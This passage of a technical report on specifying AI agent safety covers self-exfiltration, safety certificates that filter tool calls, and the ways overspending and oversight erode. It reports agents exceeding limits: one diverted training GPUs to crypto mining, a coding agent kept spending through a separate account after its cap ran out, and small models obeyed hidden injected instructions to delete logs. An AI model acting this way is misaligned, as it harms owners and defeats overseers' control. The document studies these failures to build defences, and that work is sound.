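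Existing analyses mostly concern either preparation or the last resort. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on preparation, points out that authorities have to know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. A register of chips would raise μ for running copies but not for copies stored on disks.

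*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last-resort responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI built to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of these is reliable, and all could do enormous collateral damage. Shutting down the internet might well be worse than the escape of a mediocre model, so even where there is a way out of *B*, people may not be willing to take it.

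Responders would also need to identify the threat. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior US officials faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. The participants learned that the attackers were uncontrolled agents only after about a week of game time, when the agents were already spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. A week is a long time if copies multiply in under an hour, though an exercise is not evidence of how quickly responders could attribute a real attack.

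EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's Control Room, a system for stopping the company's own models, can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This helps keep *k* at zero, but it can't return *k* to zero once a copy is on an outside machine, because that copy doesn't depend on OpenAI's system.

Treating *B* as closed is the sensible default for verification. It probably overstates how permanent one running copy is if its developer notices it on the first day. But assuming a recovery that then fails would be a much worse mistake, and no developer has a tested recovery procedure that would justify the assumption.

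### After the weights are out

Entering *B* is not necessarily a catastrophe. Leike expected that an escaped model would probably fail to build more capable successors, because that would take many processors and world-class research skills. It would then gradually fall behind newer models. It might just try to pay for its own computing, perhaps through crime, or other people might steal and misuse it. He thought this could cause a lot of chaos without necessarily being catastrophic.

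A lack of research skill is a less dependable barrier than it was in 2023, since OpenAI now places its model GPT-6.2 Astra in the "High" tier for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes. The shortage of processors remains. The experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less worried about AI getting out of control on its own than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques.

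Leike also noticed that as security improves, the models that still escape will be the more capable ones. Suppose ten models would escape under weak security, with nine doing $1 million of damage each and the tenth doing $100 million. If tighter security stops only the nine, escapes fall by 90%, but damage falls only from $109 million to $100 million, about 8%. A company that tracked only its reachability probability would think it had solved most of the problem.

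Self-exfiltration still suits a reachability specification better than most harms do. It happens at an identifiable point, when a full copy first exists on an outside machine, and after that the developer can't count on undoing it. The damage that follows grows with how long the copies run, how many there are, and how much money and how many computers they acquire. But the specification treats it as a single entry into *B*, whether an administrator deletes one copy within the hour or a thousand copies run for a year.

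## Specifying irreversible harm as a probability rather than a cost

A bound on the chance of entering *B* is useful only if someone can check it, and nobody knows in advance how a company's files and tools will respond to an agent. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) calculate such a bound from an agent's ordinary logs. They place a filter between the language model and its tools, then bound the probability that the model does irreversible harm during one task. The bound holds for any model behind the filter, so a company can switch models without recalculating it.

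### From a transcript to a few facts

A language model chooses its next action based on the whole transcript, which keeps growing. Baheri and Wei reduce the transcript to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions that an engineer chooses, such as whether the agent can write files, whether it is in a protected directory and whether it has already made an irreversible call. Each combination of answers is a state. The actions are types of tool call, and one of them, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person.

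For each state, the filter lists the permitted actions, which always include HALT. If the model proposes a forbidden action, the software blocks it and either halts or requests another proposal. The filter restricts only what the software carries out, so the model can base its proposals on the entire transcript, choose them at random or try to cause harm.

The calculation depends on five assumptions, each of which excludes something that could matter in practice:

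| Assumption | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | The facts and the action alone determine the chances of each next state | A script planted earlier or a backup about to expire, unless one of the facts records it |
| Irreversibility | No action leads out of an unsafe state | Any credit for recovery, such as Railway restoring PocketOS's data |
| Safe stop | HALT always works and is always safe | Harm that continues after the agent stops, such as a deletion it has already scheduled |
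| Controller independence | A call has the same effects whichever model makes it | People or software that react to the agent's identity, and differences in a call's details that its type leaves out |
| Complete outcomes | The engineer has listed everything each call could lead to | Surprises, such as a volume deletion that also removes the backups |

Being wrong about irreversibility matters less than being wrong about any of the other assumptions. If recovery turns out to be possible, the bound still holds, though the harm it describes may be less serious. An error in any other assumption can make the bound too low.

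### Two rounds of the calculation

Let *D*(*s*) be the permitted actions in state *s*, and let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the highest probability of reaching a bad state within *k* more steps that any model behind the filter could achieve. *V*₀ is 1 in the bad states and 0 everywhere else. For a state that is neither bad nor halted,

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s' \in S} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s')$$

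while *V*ₖ stays at 1 in the bad states and 0 after HALT. This is called value iteration, and here it assumes the worst permitted choice at every step.

Suppose an agent can be in one of three states: working, records deleted or halted. While working, it can halt, answer mail (which never deletes anything) or run a cleanup command that has a 1% chance of deleting the records. Unless it halts or deletes the records, it keeps working.

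| First action | Worst risk within one step | Worst risk within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| HALT | 0% | 0% |
| Answer mail | 0% | 1% |
| Run cleanup | 1% | 1.99% |

In the first round, the worst choice is cleanup, so *V*₁(working) = 0.01. In the second round, answering mail has a risk of 0.01, because the agent might run cleanup next. Running cleanup first has a risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. This is the larger risk, so *V*₂(working) = 0.0199.

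These figures assume that the 1% is known. In practice an engineer has to estimate it from logs, and Baheri and Wei use the worst probabilities that the logs can't rule out. For each pair of state and action, the engineer decides how many logged outcomes to use before looking at any of them. This matters because the agent's earlier results influence which actions it tries and how often, so choosing the sample size afterwards could bias the estimate. If the engineer uses *n* outcomes, the true probabilities should lie within a total distance

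$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln\left(\frac{(2^m - 2)R}{\alpha}\right)}$$

of the observed frequencies. Here *m* is the number of possible outcomes, *R* is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and α is the chance that the logs are misleading. The total distance adds up the differences over all the outcomes, so at most β/2 of the probability can move from harmless outcomes to harmful ones.

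Suppose the logs contain 10,000 cleanups, 1% of which deleted the records, and the company wants 95% confidence. Then β/2 is about 0.0136, and the calculation has to use a deletion probability of 2.36% per cleanup. The two rounds now give risks of 2.36% and 4.66%. If the company tolerates a 3% risk over two steps, it needs about 71,000 logged cleanups, or it can forbid cleanup, which reduces the certified risk to zero and still lets the agent answer mail.

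If the logs contain too few outcomes for some pair, the calculation assumes the worst outcome on the engineer's list, so harmful events don't have to appear in the logs. Baheri and Wei prove that, under the five assumptions and with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the logs, no model behind the filter has a higher risk than the calculated bound.

The method needs a lot of data when the agent has to use an action that carries a small risk. With this formula, showing that a 1 in 10,000 risk is no greater than 2 in 10,000 would take about 184 million logged calls, even with only one uncertain pair. An interval designed for rare yes-or-no events would need roughly 60,000. The certificate is most practical when the filter can forbid the dangerous actions completely.

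A filter that permits only HALT always passes, but it stops the agent from doing any useful work. Baheri and Wei therefore start by permitting every action and then forbid actions one at a time, preferring those whose removal reduces the risk most while sacrificing little useful work. They don't claim that the result is the least restrictive filter possible.

### Zero unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes

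The bound was valid but loose on a small grid where Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities. A filter built from 12,000 logged episodes certified a risk of at most 7.2% over 16 steps, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. When they repeated the test with 100 new sets of logs at each of two dataset sizes, the true risk was below the certified risk every time. The drawback of this caution was that the filter in the first test blocked about half of the available state-action pairs.

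The second test used a simulated file system in which an agent had to get confirmation before changing a live file. The agent could cause harm in either of two ways: by giving itself access to the protected directory before it had confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from a scripted agent that never did either. A simpler filter treated the logged frequencies as exact and certified zero risk, but an adversary caused harm under it in all 200 repetitions. The filter that allowed for uncertainty blocked the adversary every time and forbade only 4.2% of the pairs.

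They then put seven controllers behind the same filter: the scripted agent, and three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 with two randomness settings each. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with hidden instructions to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, which puts the average rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

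The largest model followed the hidden instructions in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes when it ran without the filter at its less random setting. The filter stopped every attack and left the model's success rate at 55.3%. The filter raised the middle-sized model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the model asked for confirmation after the filter blocked its attempt to skip that step. The smallest model, at the same setting, kept proposing a forbidden call until the software halted it, and never completed the task.

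The theorem predicts the experiment's zero unsafe outcomes, because the filter blocks both routes to harm in a simulation whose rules Baheri and Wei wrote. The experiment is better evidence that agents can still work under the filter than that the assumptions hold in a real company. The models are also small and date from 2024. A more capable one might find a route that the chosen facts don't cover, such as writing a harmless-looking script that deletes the logs when someone else runs it. It might also get around the filter, for example with a stray access token like the one the PocketOS agent used.

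The Markov assumption is the hardest to check. Baheri and Wei tested whether the previous state helped to predict the next one, and found no sign that it did in either environment. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected the problem in 4 of 7 pairs. Passing this test doesn't show that the assumption is true, since older events could still matter. Small departures from the assumption can also raise the risk bound considerably. If the probabilities can vary with the transcript by a total distance η, the bound over *H* steps can rise by up to *H*η/2. Over 10 steps, an η of 0.01 could add 5 percentage points, which is the whole risk budget in the file-system test.

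The bound also covers only one task. A company that accepts a 5% risk per task and runs 100 independent tasks could have a 99% chance of at least one disaster, so it has to set its risk budget for the whole period it cares about.

### Predicting harm during a run

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also reduces an agent's behavior to yes-or-no facts, but predicts what this particular agent is likely to do. The system learns a Markov chain from earlier runs. During a new run, it uses the agent's current state to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

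In simulated household tasks, an agent without the monitor was unsafe in 40.63% of runs and completed the task in 59.38%. Stopping the agent whenever its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe runs to 2.60%, but also cut completion to 10.42%. Warning the agent and letting it reconsider gave a better balance, with 14.07% of runs unsafe and 47.74% completed.

ProbGuard also gave early warnings in a driving simulator. With a threshold of 30%, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms. Raising the threshold to 70% extended the warning time to as much as 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard then raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

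Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs, but by their own analysis, certifying the household models takes between 530 and 100,000. Their results show that the monitor is useful but don't establish that its probabilities are accurate. A chain learned from one agent may also be wrong for the agent that replaces it. Baheri and Wei's certificate covered only the agent in their logs, and it failed against the adversary in every repetition.

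### The same harm as an average

Most research on safe reinforcement learning (training by reward while respecting safety limits) uses costs instead. The standard model is a constrained MDP, in which the agent earns a reward *r* and has to keep its expected cost below a limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le L$$

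Wachi and colleagues use the term "state constraint" for a constraint whose cost is 1 in a bad state and 0 elsewhere. It limits the expected number of steps spent in bad states, discounted if γ is below 1.

A limit on the average can permit harm in every run. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent satisfies such a constraint as long as the total violation stays within the limit. If the limit is one bad step per run, an agent that exposes customer data for exactly one step in every run meets the constraint, although its reachability probability is 1.

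A limit on the average cost also permits rare disasters, but it can control how rare they are. If the company charges the office agent $5,000 once for a deletion and nothing for anything else, an average limit of $50 is the same as limiting the chance of a deletion to 1%. The problem arises when several harms share one limit. The office agent wastes $500 on average and has a 9.5% chance of deleting the records, so its expected total is $976. If it cut its waste by $400, it could raise its chance of a deletion by 8 percentage points without changing the total.

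### When reward outweighs the price

Developers often drop the limit and simply subtract a penalty *p* from the agent's reward if the bad event happens. The agent will then accept the risk whenever the reward is large enough. Suppose each step of work earns $1 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a deletion, which ends the job. Another step is worth taking if

$$1 > 0.0001\,p$$

With any penalty below $10,000, the agent works all 1,000 steps and has a 9.5% chance of deleting the records. With any penalty above $10,000, it halts immediately. A company that tolerates a 1% chance wants the agent to stop after about 100 steps, but no penalty makes that the single best choice. At exactly $10,000, stopping at any step is as good as continuing. Chen and colleagues note more generally that a fixed penalty isn't guaranteed to give the same solution as a bound on the probability.

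A very large penalty for unsafe behavior can produce policies that are safe because they never achieve the goal, as Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) warn in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*. A moderate penalty can work well if it happens to be the right size. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat and found that ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe and effective as their own method. But the right size depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

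*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the best defense of penalties. It proves that a large enough finite penalty always exists, and that increasing it further does no harm. The proof assumes that the system has no randomness, that failure is absorbing, and that the agent starts where it can avoid failure forever. These assumptions may hold for a robot that can always steer around a cliff, but they don't hold for the office agent, because every step of its work carries some risk and only halting is completely safe.

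### How discounting hides late disasters

Discounting is especially unsuitable for permanent harm. With γ = 0.99, an event at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the same event at step 0, so the $5,000 deletion costs only $33. An agent can also halve the cost of a disaster by delaying it 69 steps, even though the company loses the same records.

Adding up the discounted chance of a deletion at each step gives about 0.99% for the office agent over 1,000 steps. The agent would therefore pass a 1% limit even though its true risk of a deletion is 9.5%.

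*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) explains what the smaller number, 0.99%, measures. A discounted safety value equals the probability of staying safe if the run has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step. With γ = 0.99, the run lasts about 100 steps on average, so 0.99% is the risk of harm over a much shorter job. That would be reasonable if the job ended at random in this way, but not if the agent keeps working for all 1,000 steps.

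Discounting shrinks distant harm even when the harm is written as a reachability probability. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) trains agents with a discounted measure of the first violation, which rises if a violation becomes more likely or is expected sooner. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.1 could mean a 10% chance of an immediate violation or a certain one about 229 steps away. The measure may be a useful warning signal during training, but a verifier needs to distinguish the two cases.

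A larger penalty can compensate for discounting, but it has to grow exponentially with the delay. In the setting that Massiani and colleagues study, a penalty for failure at step 500 has to be about 152 times as large as one at step 0 to have the same effect. The failure may also become unavoidable long before it happens, so the penalty has to be large enough to influence a much earlier decision.

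Discounting keeps infinite sums finite and makes the equations easier to solve, but it isn't necessary when a task has a fixed number of steps. Baheri and Wei use no discount, so a deletion at the last step counts as much as one at the first.

### A cost that implies the probability bound

None of this means that costs can't express a bound on the probability. Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that a suitable cost constraint implies one, and in November 2026 Mestres and colleagues extended the result to discounted costs. For a tolerated risk δ, they charge

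$$c(s_t) = \mathbf{1}\{s_t \in B\} - \frac{\delta}{H+1}$$

at each step from 0 to *H*. A bad step costs almost 1, and a safe step earns a tiny credit. If the expected discounted total is at most zero, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\left(s_t \in B \text{ for some } t \le H\right) \le \delta\,\kappa(\gamma), \qquad \kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{H+1}\sum_{k=0}^{H}\gamma^{-k}$$

Without discounting, κ is 1 and the proof is short. The credits add up to δ over the whole run, so the expected number of bad steps, and therefore the reachability probability, is at most δ.

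The result requires a fixed, finite horizon, and with discounting it is useful only if γ is close enough to 1 for that horizon. With γ = 0.99, a 1% target becomes a guarantee of about 1.7% over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, κ is about 2,300 and the guarantee is useless. With γ = 0.9999, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is about 1.05%. A developer can restore the exact target by dividing the credit by κ, which makes the constraint stricter.

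For tasks with no fixed end, Paternain and colleagues prove that a discounted constraint can keep an agent safe up to a chosen time *T*. To guarantee that at least one policy can satisfy the constraint, they assume that a policy exists whose risk of ever failing is at most γᵀ(1 − γ)δ, where δ is the allowed risk of failure up to *T*. If the allowed risk is 1% up to step 500 and γ = 0.99, that policy's risk of ever failing can be at most about 1 in 1.5 million. The office agent could meet that limit only by halting almost immediately.

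The cost constraint is also stricter than the probability bound it implies, so an agent can meet the bound and still fail the constraint. An agent that spends 100 steps in a bad state in 1% of its runs has a risk of 1%, but its expected number of bad steps is 1, far above the 0.01 that the constraint allows. Chen and colleagues show that, if the agent can represent every policy, this extra strictness reduces reward by at most about λδ, where λ measures how much reward the agent could gain from a slightly looser constraint.

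Irreversible harm makes the mismatch worse, because every step after a deletion also counts as a bad step. Over 1,000 steps, the office agent has a 9.5% chance of deleting the records, but it spends an average of about 48 steps without them. To meet this cost constraint with δ at 9.5%, it would have to be about 500 times less likely to delete the records at each step.

Charging only for the step that enters the bad state avoids this:

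$$c(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \mathbf{1}\{s_t \notin B,\ s_{t+1} \in B\}$$

If the agent starts outside *B* and can never leave it after entering, it incurs this cost at most once. Without discounting, its expected total cost equals the probability of reaching *B*, so limiting that cost to δ gives the original specification. If the agent can leave *B*, the modeler can use the flag from the deletion example to count the cost only on the first entry. To translate in the other direction, from an accumulated cost to a bad state, the modeler must add a counter to the state that tracks the cost so far.

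Costs are still useful for training because they can give the agent feedback before anything goes wrong. Mestres and colleagues found that learning tended to stall when they used the probability constraint directly, possibly because its signal was too sparse. They switched to a smoother cost that also encourages the agent to keep its distance from unsafe states, and used it to train policies for a real humanoid robot and a drone. Their experiments didn't meet all the conditions of their theorems, so the good results don't guarantee that those policies are safe. A developer can still train an agent this way, then check the finished agent against an undiscounted bound on the probability of irreversible harm, which lower costs elsewhere can't offset.

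## Damage that accumulates, and the drain of resources

A company can measure the buildup of the office agent's overspending in several ways, and whether the agent counts as safe can depend on which measure the company uses.

### Totals, levels, windows and averages

Let *c*ₜ be the damage done at step *t*, counting from step 1. The simplest measure is the running total:

$$C_t = C_{t-1} + c_t$$

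It starts at zero and can't fall, because no step does negative damage. The mileage on a car works the same way.

Some damage partly heals. If a share ρ of the existing damage disappears at each step, the remaining level is

$$X_t = (1-\rho)\,X_{t-1} + c_t$$

Many medicines roughly follow this rule. Each dose adds to the amount in the blood, and the body clears a share of whatever is there.

A bank that lets a customer withdraw at most $500 in any 24 hours uses a window, which counts only the last *w* steps:

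$$W_t = \sum_{i=\max(1,\,t-w+1)}^{t} c_i$$

A long-run average spreads the damage over the whole run, as when a driver works out how much fuel a car has used per mile over its lifetime:

$$A = \limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

The "lim sup" is the highest value that the average keeps returning to, and it is used because the average may never settle down. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives a finite version that limits the expected average over *T* steps. If *T* is fixed, this is the same as limiting the expected total to *T* times the limit on the average.

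Suppose a company wants to keep the damage below 11 units. The table compares damage that arrives steadily with damage that arrives in a single burst, assuming that 10% of the damage heals at each step and the window is 10 steps.

| Measure | One unit at every step | 20 units at step 1, then nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | Reaches 11 at step 11 | Stays at 20 forever |
| Level with healing | Approaches 10, never reaches 11 | Starts at 20, below 11 from step 7 |
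| Window | Never exceeds 10 | 20 until step 10, then 0 |
| Long-run average | 1 per step | 0 per step |

With healing, the trickle produces a damage level of 10(1 − 0.9ᵗ) after t steps, which is 6.5 after 10 steps and 9.95 after 50. By then, healing removes nearly as much damage as each step adds, so the agent could continue forever without the level reaching 11. Without healing, the level reaches 11 at step 11.

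This result is sensitive to the healing rate. If 9% of the damage heals at each step instead of 10%, the level reaches 11 at step 49. A company that relies on recovery therefore has to measure the healing rate, and an error of one percentage point can reverse the result.

Whether damage reaches a given level also depends on how it heals. A repair team that can fix at most one unit per step can't speed up as the damage gets worse. If the agent does 1.1 units of damage per step, the total grows by 0.1 each step and reaches 11 at step 110. If 10% of the damage heals each step instead, the total approaches 11 but never reaches it. Proportional healing is the more optimistic assumption, because it implies that healing speeds up as damage gets worse.

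Random damage can exceed a limit even when its average level stays below it. *Damage Models*, a textbook chapter on reliability, analyzes materials such as rubber, in which damage from random shocks fades over time. Suppose that one shock arrives per step on average and does one unit of damage on average, and that damage fades at a rate of 10% per step. The chapter's formulas give a long-run mean level of 10. But if shock sizes follow an exponential distribution, with small shocks common and large ones rare, the level is above 11 about 34% of the time. If the limit were 11, a verifier who checked only the mean would approve this system, although almost every sufficiently long run exceeds the limit.

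Discounting can produce the same reassuring total as healing. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total for one unit of damage per step also approaches 10, even if nothing heals and the undiscounted total grows forever.

The long-run average is the least strict of the four measures. A finite burst of damage has no effect on it, however large, so a run has no bad prefix, meaning an opening stretch after which the rule is broken whatever happens next. However much the agent has wasted so far, it could still bring the average down by behaving well for long enough. The other three measures do have bad prefixes once someone sets a limit, because a run that exceeds the limit has broken the rule even if the damage later heals.

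### One extreme shock or many small ones

Engineers have studied failure from accumulated damage for decades. *Shock Models and Wear Processes* (Esary, Marshall and Proschan, 1973) analyzes how long a device lasts when shocks hit it at random times, including the case where it fails once the total damage passes a threshold. *Cumulative Shock Models* (Gut, 1990) shows that a more general theory of random walks can handle this case.

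Gut (2001), in *Mixed shock models*, sets the cumulative model beside one in which a single extreme shock causes the failure. If *Y*ₙ is the size of the *n*th shock and *L* is the limit, the numbers of shocks until failure are

$$N_{\text{extreme}} = \min\{n : Y_n > L\}, \qquad N_{\text{cumulative}} = \min\{n : Y_1 + \cdots + Y_n > L\}$$

Gut's basement in Uppsala provided an example of each. It flooded in August 1997 after about an hour of extremely heavy rain, and again a year later after a few days of intermittent rain.

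The two models can give very different results for the same shocks. Suppose shock sizes are exponentially distributed with a mean of one unit, and the limit is 10 units. The formulas in *Damage Models* give an average of 11 shocks until the total passes the limit, but about 22,000 until a single shock does.

The two models also differ in their hazard, which is the probability that a surviving device will fail at the next shock. In the extreme-shock model, the hazard stays at about 1 in 22,000 because earlier shocks leave no damage. In the cumulative model, it starts at the same value but rises to 23% by the 11th shock and 54% by the 21st.

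Cumulative failure is therefore easier to predict. The office agent, which wastes a dollar on half its steps, passes a $550 limit after 1,102 steps on average, with a standard deviation of only 33. Its first deletion comes after 10,000 steps on average, but the standard deviation is also about 10,000. A company can schedule a review shortly before the overspending is likely to pass the limit, but it can't time a review for the deletion in the same way, because the chance of a deletion is the same at every step.

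That advantage disappears if the company doesn't know the limit and can't see the damage. In one version in *Damage Models*, the failure level itself is random. If both the failure level and the shock sizes follow exponential distributions, the hazard is constant:

$$h = \frac{\text{mean damage per shock}}{\text{mean failure level} + \text{mean damage per shock}}$$

With a mean failure level of 9 and a mean shock of 1, the hazard is 10% at every shock. The damage keeps growing, but each shock the device survives is evidence that its failure level is high, and in this special case the two effects cancel exactly. An observer who sees only when devices fail could not tell this gradual damage from a series of independent accidents.

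### How agents drain resources

In May 2026 an operator gave an agent full access to an account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and a deadline for scanning a hobbyist network called DN42. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose to use five large servers, along with load balancers and other services. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, creating duplicates each time. About a day later the operator noticed a charge of $6,531.30. People in the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

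AWS later cut the bill to $1,894. This reduced the operator's net loss by 71% but not its gross spending, which is a total that never falls. Gut allows for such reversals in the cumulative model by letting individual shocks be negative as long as the average is positive. A company that wants to count refunds should measure its net loss, though a cloud provider may not always grant them.

The servers also kept running up charges between the agent's actions. *Damage Models* describes a similar drain in batteries, which lose charge both during use and slowly on their own. The cost of an agent's step therefore depends on what is already running as well as on what the agent does next. Stopping the agent doesn't stop this drain, which violates the assumption in Baheri and Wei's certificate that halting is always safe. The halting procedure has to shut down the servers too.

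Agents can leave such processes running after ordinary requests. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. One agent, asked to monitor a file, started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another test, a researcher asked two agents to keep responding to each other's messages, and the agents did so for about an hour before shutting down the process themselves. The researchers were trying to cause loops, so the tests show that such waste is possible but not how common it is.

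An agent can also drain computing power without being asked to do anything similar. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training a coding agent called ROME, reports that the agent diverted some of the graphics processors provided for its training to mining cryptocurrency. The team first learned of a problem when a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. They suspected a configuration error or a break-in, but the traffic recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code.

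That is good evidence that the agent caused the traffic. The size of the loss is unclear because the team's account of the incident doesn't include how much computing was diverted or how long the mining lasted. A limit on diverted computing would have been hard to enforce here, since the warning came from network security and not from measurements of processor use.

A developer who wants such a meter has to decide what to count. The number of processors in use is a level, which drops as soon as the mining stops. The processor-hours lost to mining are a running total, and nobody can recover those hours. Storage in use is also a level, but it drops only when someone deletes the files.

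### Limits in the world and limits someone chose

*Agents of Chaos* also tested whether an outsider could exhaust an owner's storage. A researcher sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 MB. After the tenth, the mail server stopped providing service, as it would have whether or not anyone had written a specification.

A modeler can recognize a limit in the world by comparing what actions do on either side of it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The action "drive" moves the car while some charge remains but does nothing once the battery is empty. The transition probabilities of the MDP change at the limit, so the limit is part of the model even if it isn't in the specification.

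Reaching such a limit fits the bad-state form well, because the failure happens at an identifiable point and anyone can observe it without knowing what the modeler was worried about. The state is usually not absorbing, since someone can recharge the battery, delete the attachments or put money in the account. But a company can permanently lose an order if its mail server is down for a day.

The $550 limit on the office agent's waste fails this test because the agent's actions have the same effects above and below the limit. Such a drain is a bad state only by convention. The convention is still useful because a verifier can use a cost counter to check whether the waste has passed the limit, but the resulting probability depends on where the company chose to set it.

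Companies can enforce a spending limit, for instance with a prepaid account that refuses further charges. An alert is much weaker because it can arrive late. InfoQ reports that AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. If the DN42 agent spent its $6,531 evenly over a day, it would have passed a $100 budget after about 22 minutes. At that rate, it could have spent about another $6,500 before an alert delayed by 24 hours arrived. The overshoot is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay, however low the budget is.

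AWS can record the launch of a server within minutes, so a company could estimate the cost from each server's price and running time instead of waiting for the bill. The company can also forbid the agent from launching expensive servers, as the consultant Tobias Schmidt recommends in the InfoQ article. This slows the spending but doesn't limit the total, because an agent that keeps duplicating its setup can run up a large bill with small servers.

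In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues for predicting an agent's use of resources and intervening before the budget runs out. He would also like agents to simplify their approach or ask for more resources as the budget shrinks, because stopping abruptly can throw away useful work. Enforcing a budget would then waste less work, but an agent that manages its own resource use still needs a limit it can't override, because otherwise the company is relying on the agent's own judgment, which the limit was meant to guard against.

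A spending limit works only if it covers everything the agent can spend. An empty balance should have stopped the $1,000 weekend of coding described earlier, but the account kept charging the owner's card. In July 2026 a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported a related case in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. After using up its subscription allowance, the agent found a way to continue through a separately metered account and spent $453 in one day. The allowance limited only one account, but the possible loss depended on every account the agent could reach. The same problem arises when several agents share a budget but each has its own limit.

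An agent can also obey its spending cap and still use the whole budget without producing anything, which *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) treats as a failure in its own right. Once the agent has spent a substantial part of its budget without producing anything usable, the paper's system restricts it to actions that do, such as writing a draft or returning a partial result. The bad state then depends on both spending and output, which is closer to what the company cares about than spending alone.

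If an agent sends $5,000 to the wrong person in a single payment, the loss is an extreme shock rather than a drain, even though it appears in the same running total. No earlier payments give any warning, and a monitor that tracks the total detects the loss too late, so the company needs to check the payment before it goes out. Checking each payment is not enough by itself, because an agent could send the same $5,000 in a hundred payments of $50, each small enough to pass.

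## The erosion of human oversight

A manager who has to approve each of those hundred payments may read the first few carefully and the last few hardly at all. The company then no longer has much oversight, even though it still has an approval step. Oversight here means the capacity to notice in time if the agent goes wrong and to stop it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) similarly describes control as understanding what a system is doing and being able to intervene when it departs from its task.

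A company can lose its capacity to oversee an agent suddenly, for instance if an engineer switches off a monitor or an administrator revokes a reviewer's access. This happens at a definite time, so a modeler can add "monitor off" to the bad states and treat it like a deletion. Oversight erodes more slowly when reviewers pay less attention, lose skills they no longer use, approve requests out of habit and grant the agent wider permissions.

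### What one run can't show

Suppose the office agent asks for approval 1,000 times in a month, and every request happens to be harmless. The reviewer at one company reads each request before approving it, while the reviewer at another approves them all without reading. The two logs are identical, although only the first reviewer would have caught a bad request. A trajectory doesn't capture this difference because it records only what happened.

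Neither form of specification can distinguish the two runs, because neither run enters a bad state and the accumulated damage in both is zero.

To describe a capacity, a modeler has to consider the branches a run could have taken. Branching-time logic does this, and its simplest relevant requirement is

$$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\ \textit{stopped}$$

In the formula **AG EF** *stopped*, **AG** means "at every point of every possible run", and **EF** means "at least one continuation eventually reaches". If *stopped* means that a person has halted the agent, the formula requires that a person can still halt the agent from every state the agent can reach.

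No rule about single runs can express this formula. Suppose that at each step either the agent carries on or a person stops it. Then somebody removes the off switch. This eliminates the runs that end in a stop and creates no new ones, so any rule that every run obeyed before the change still holds afterwards. But the formula was true before the change and is false afterwards. Alpern and Schneider's safety properties are all rules about single runs, so none of them can express the formula.

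The formula is also too weak to be of much practical use. It holds even if the chance of a stop is one in a million, or if the stop comes after the records are gone. A graded version fixes both problems. Let *s* be a state in which the agent is running, and let *s*⁺ be the same situation except that the agent has just begun a harmful action. Define

$$q(s) = \Pr(\text{a person stops the agent before the harm is done} \mid s^+)$$

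and require

$$q(s) \ge q_{\min} \quad \text{for every reachable } s \text{ in which the agent is running}$$

The hypothetical state *s*⁺ is necessary because a reliable agent does almost nothing that its overseer would need to stop. If we started from *s* itself, the chance of a stop would be close to zero even with a perfect overseer.

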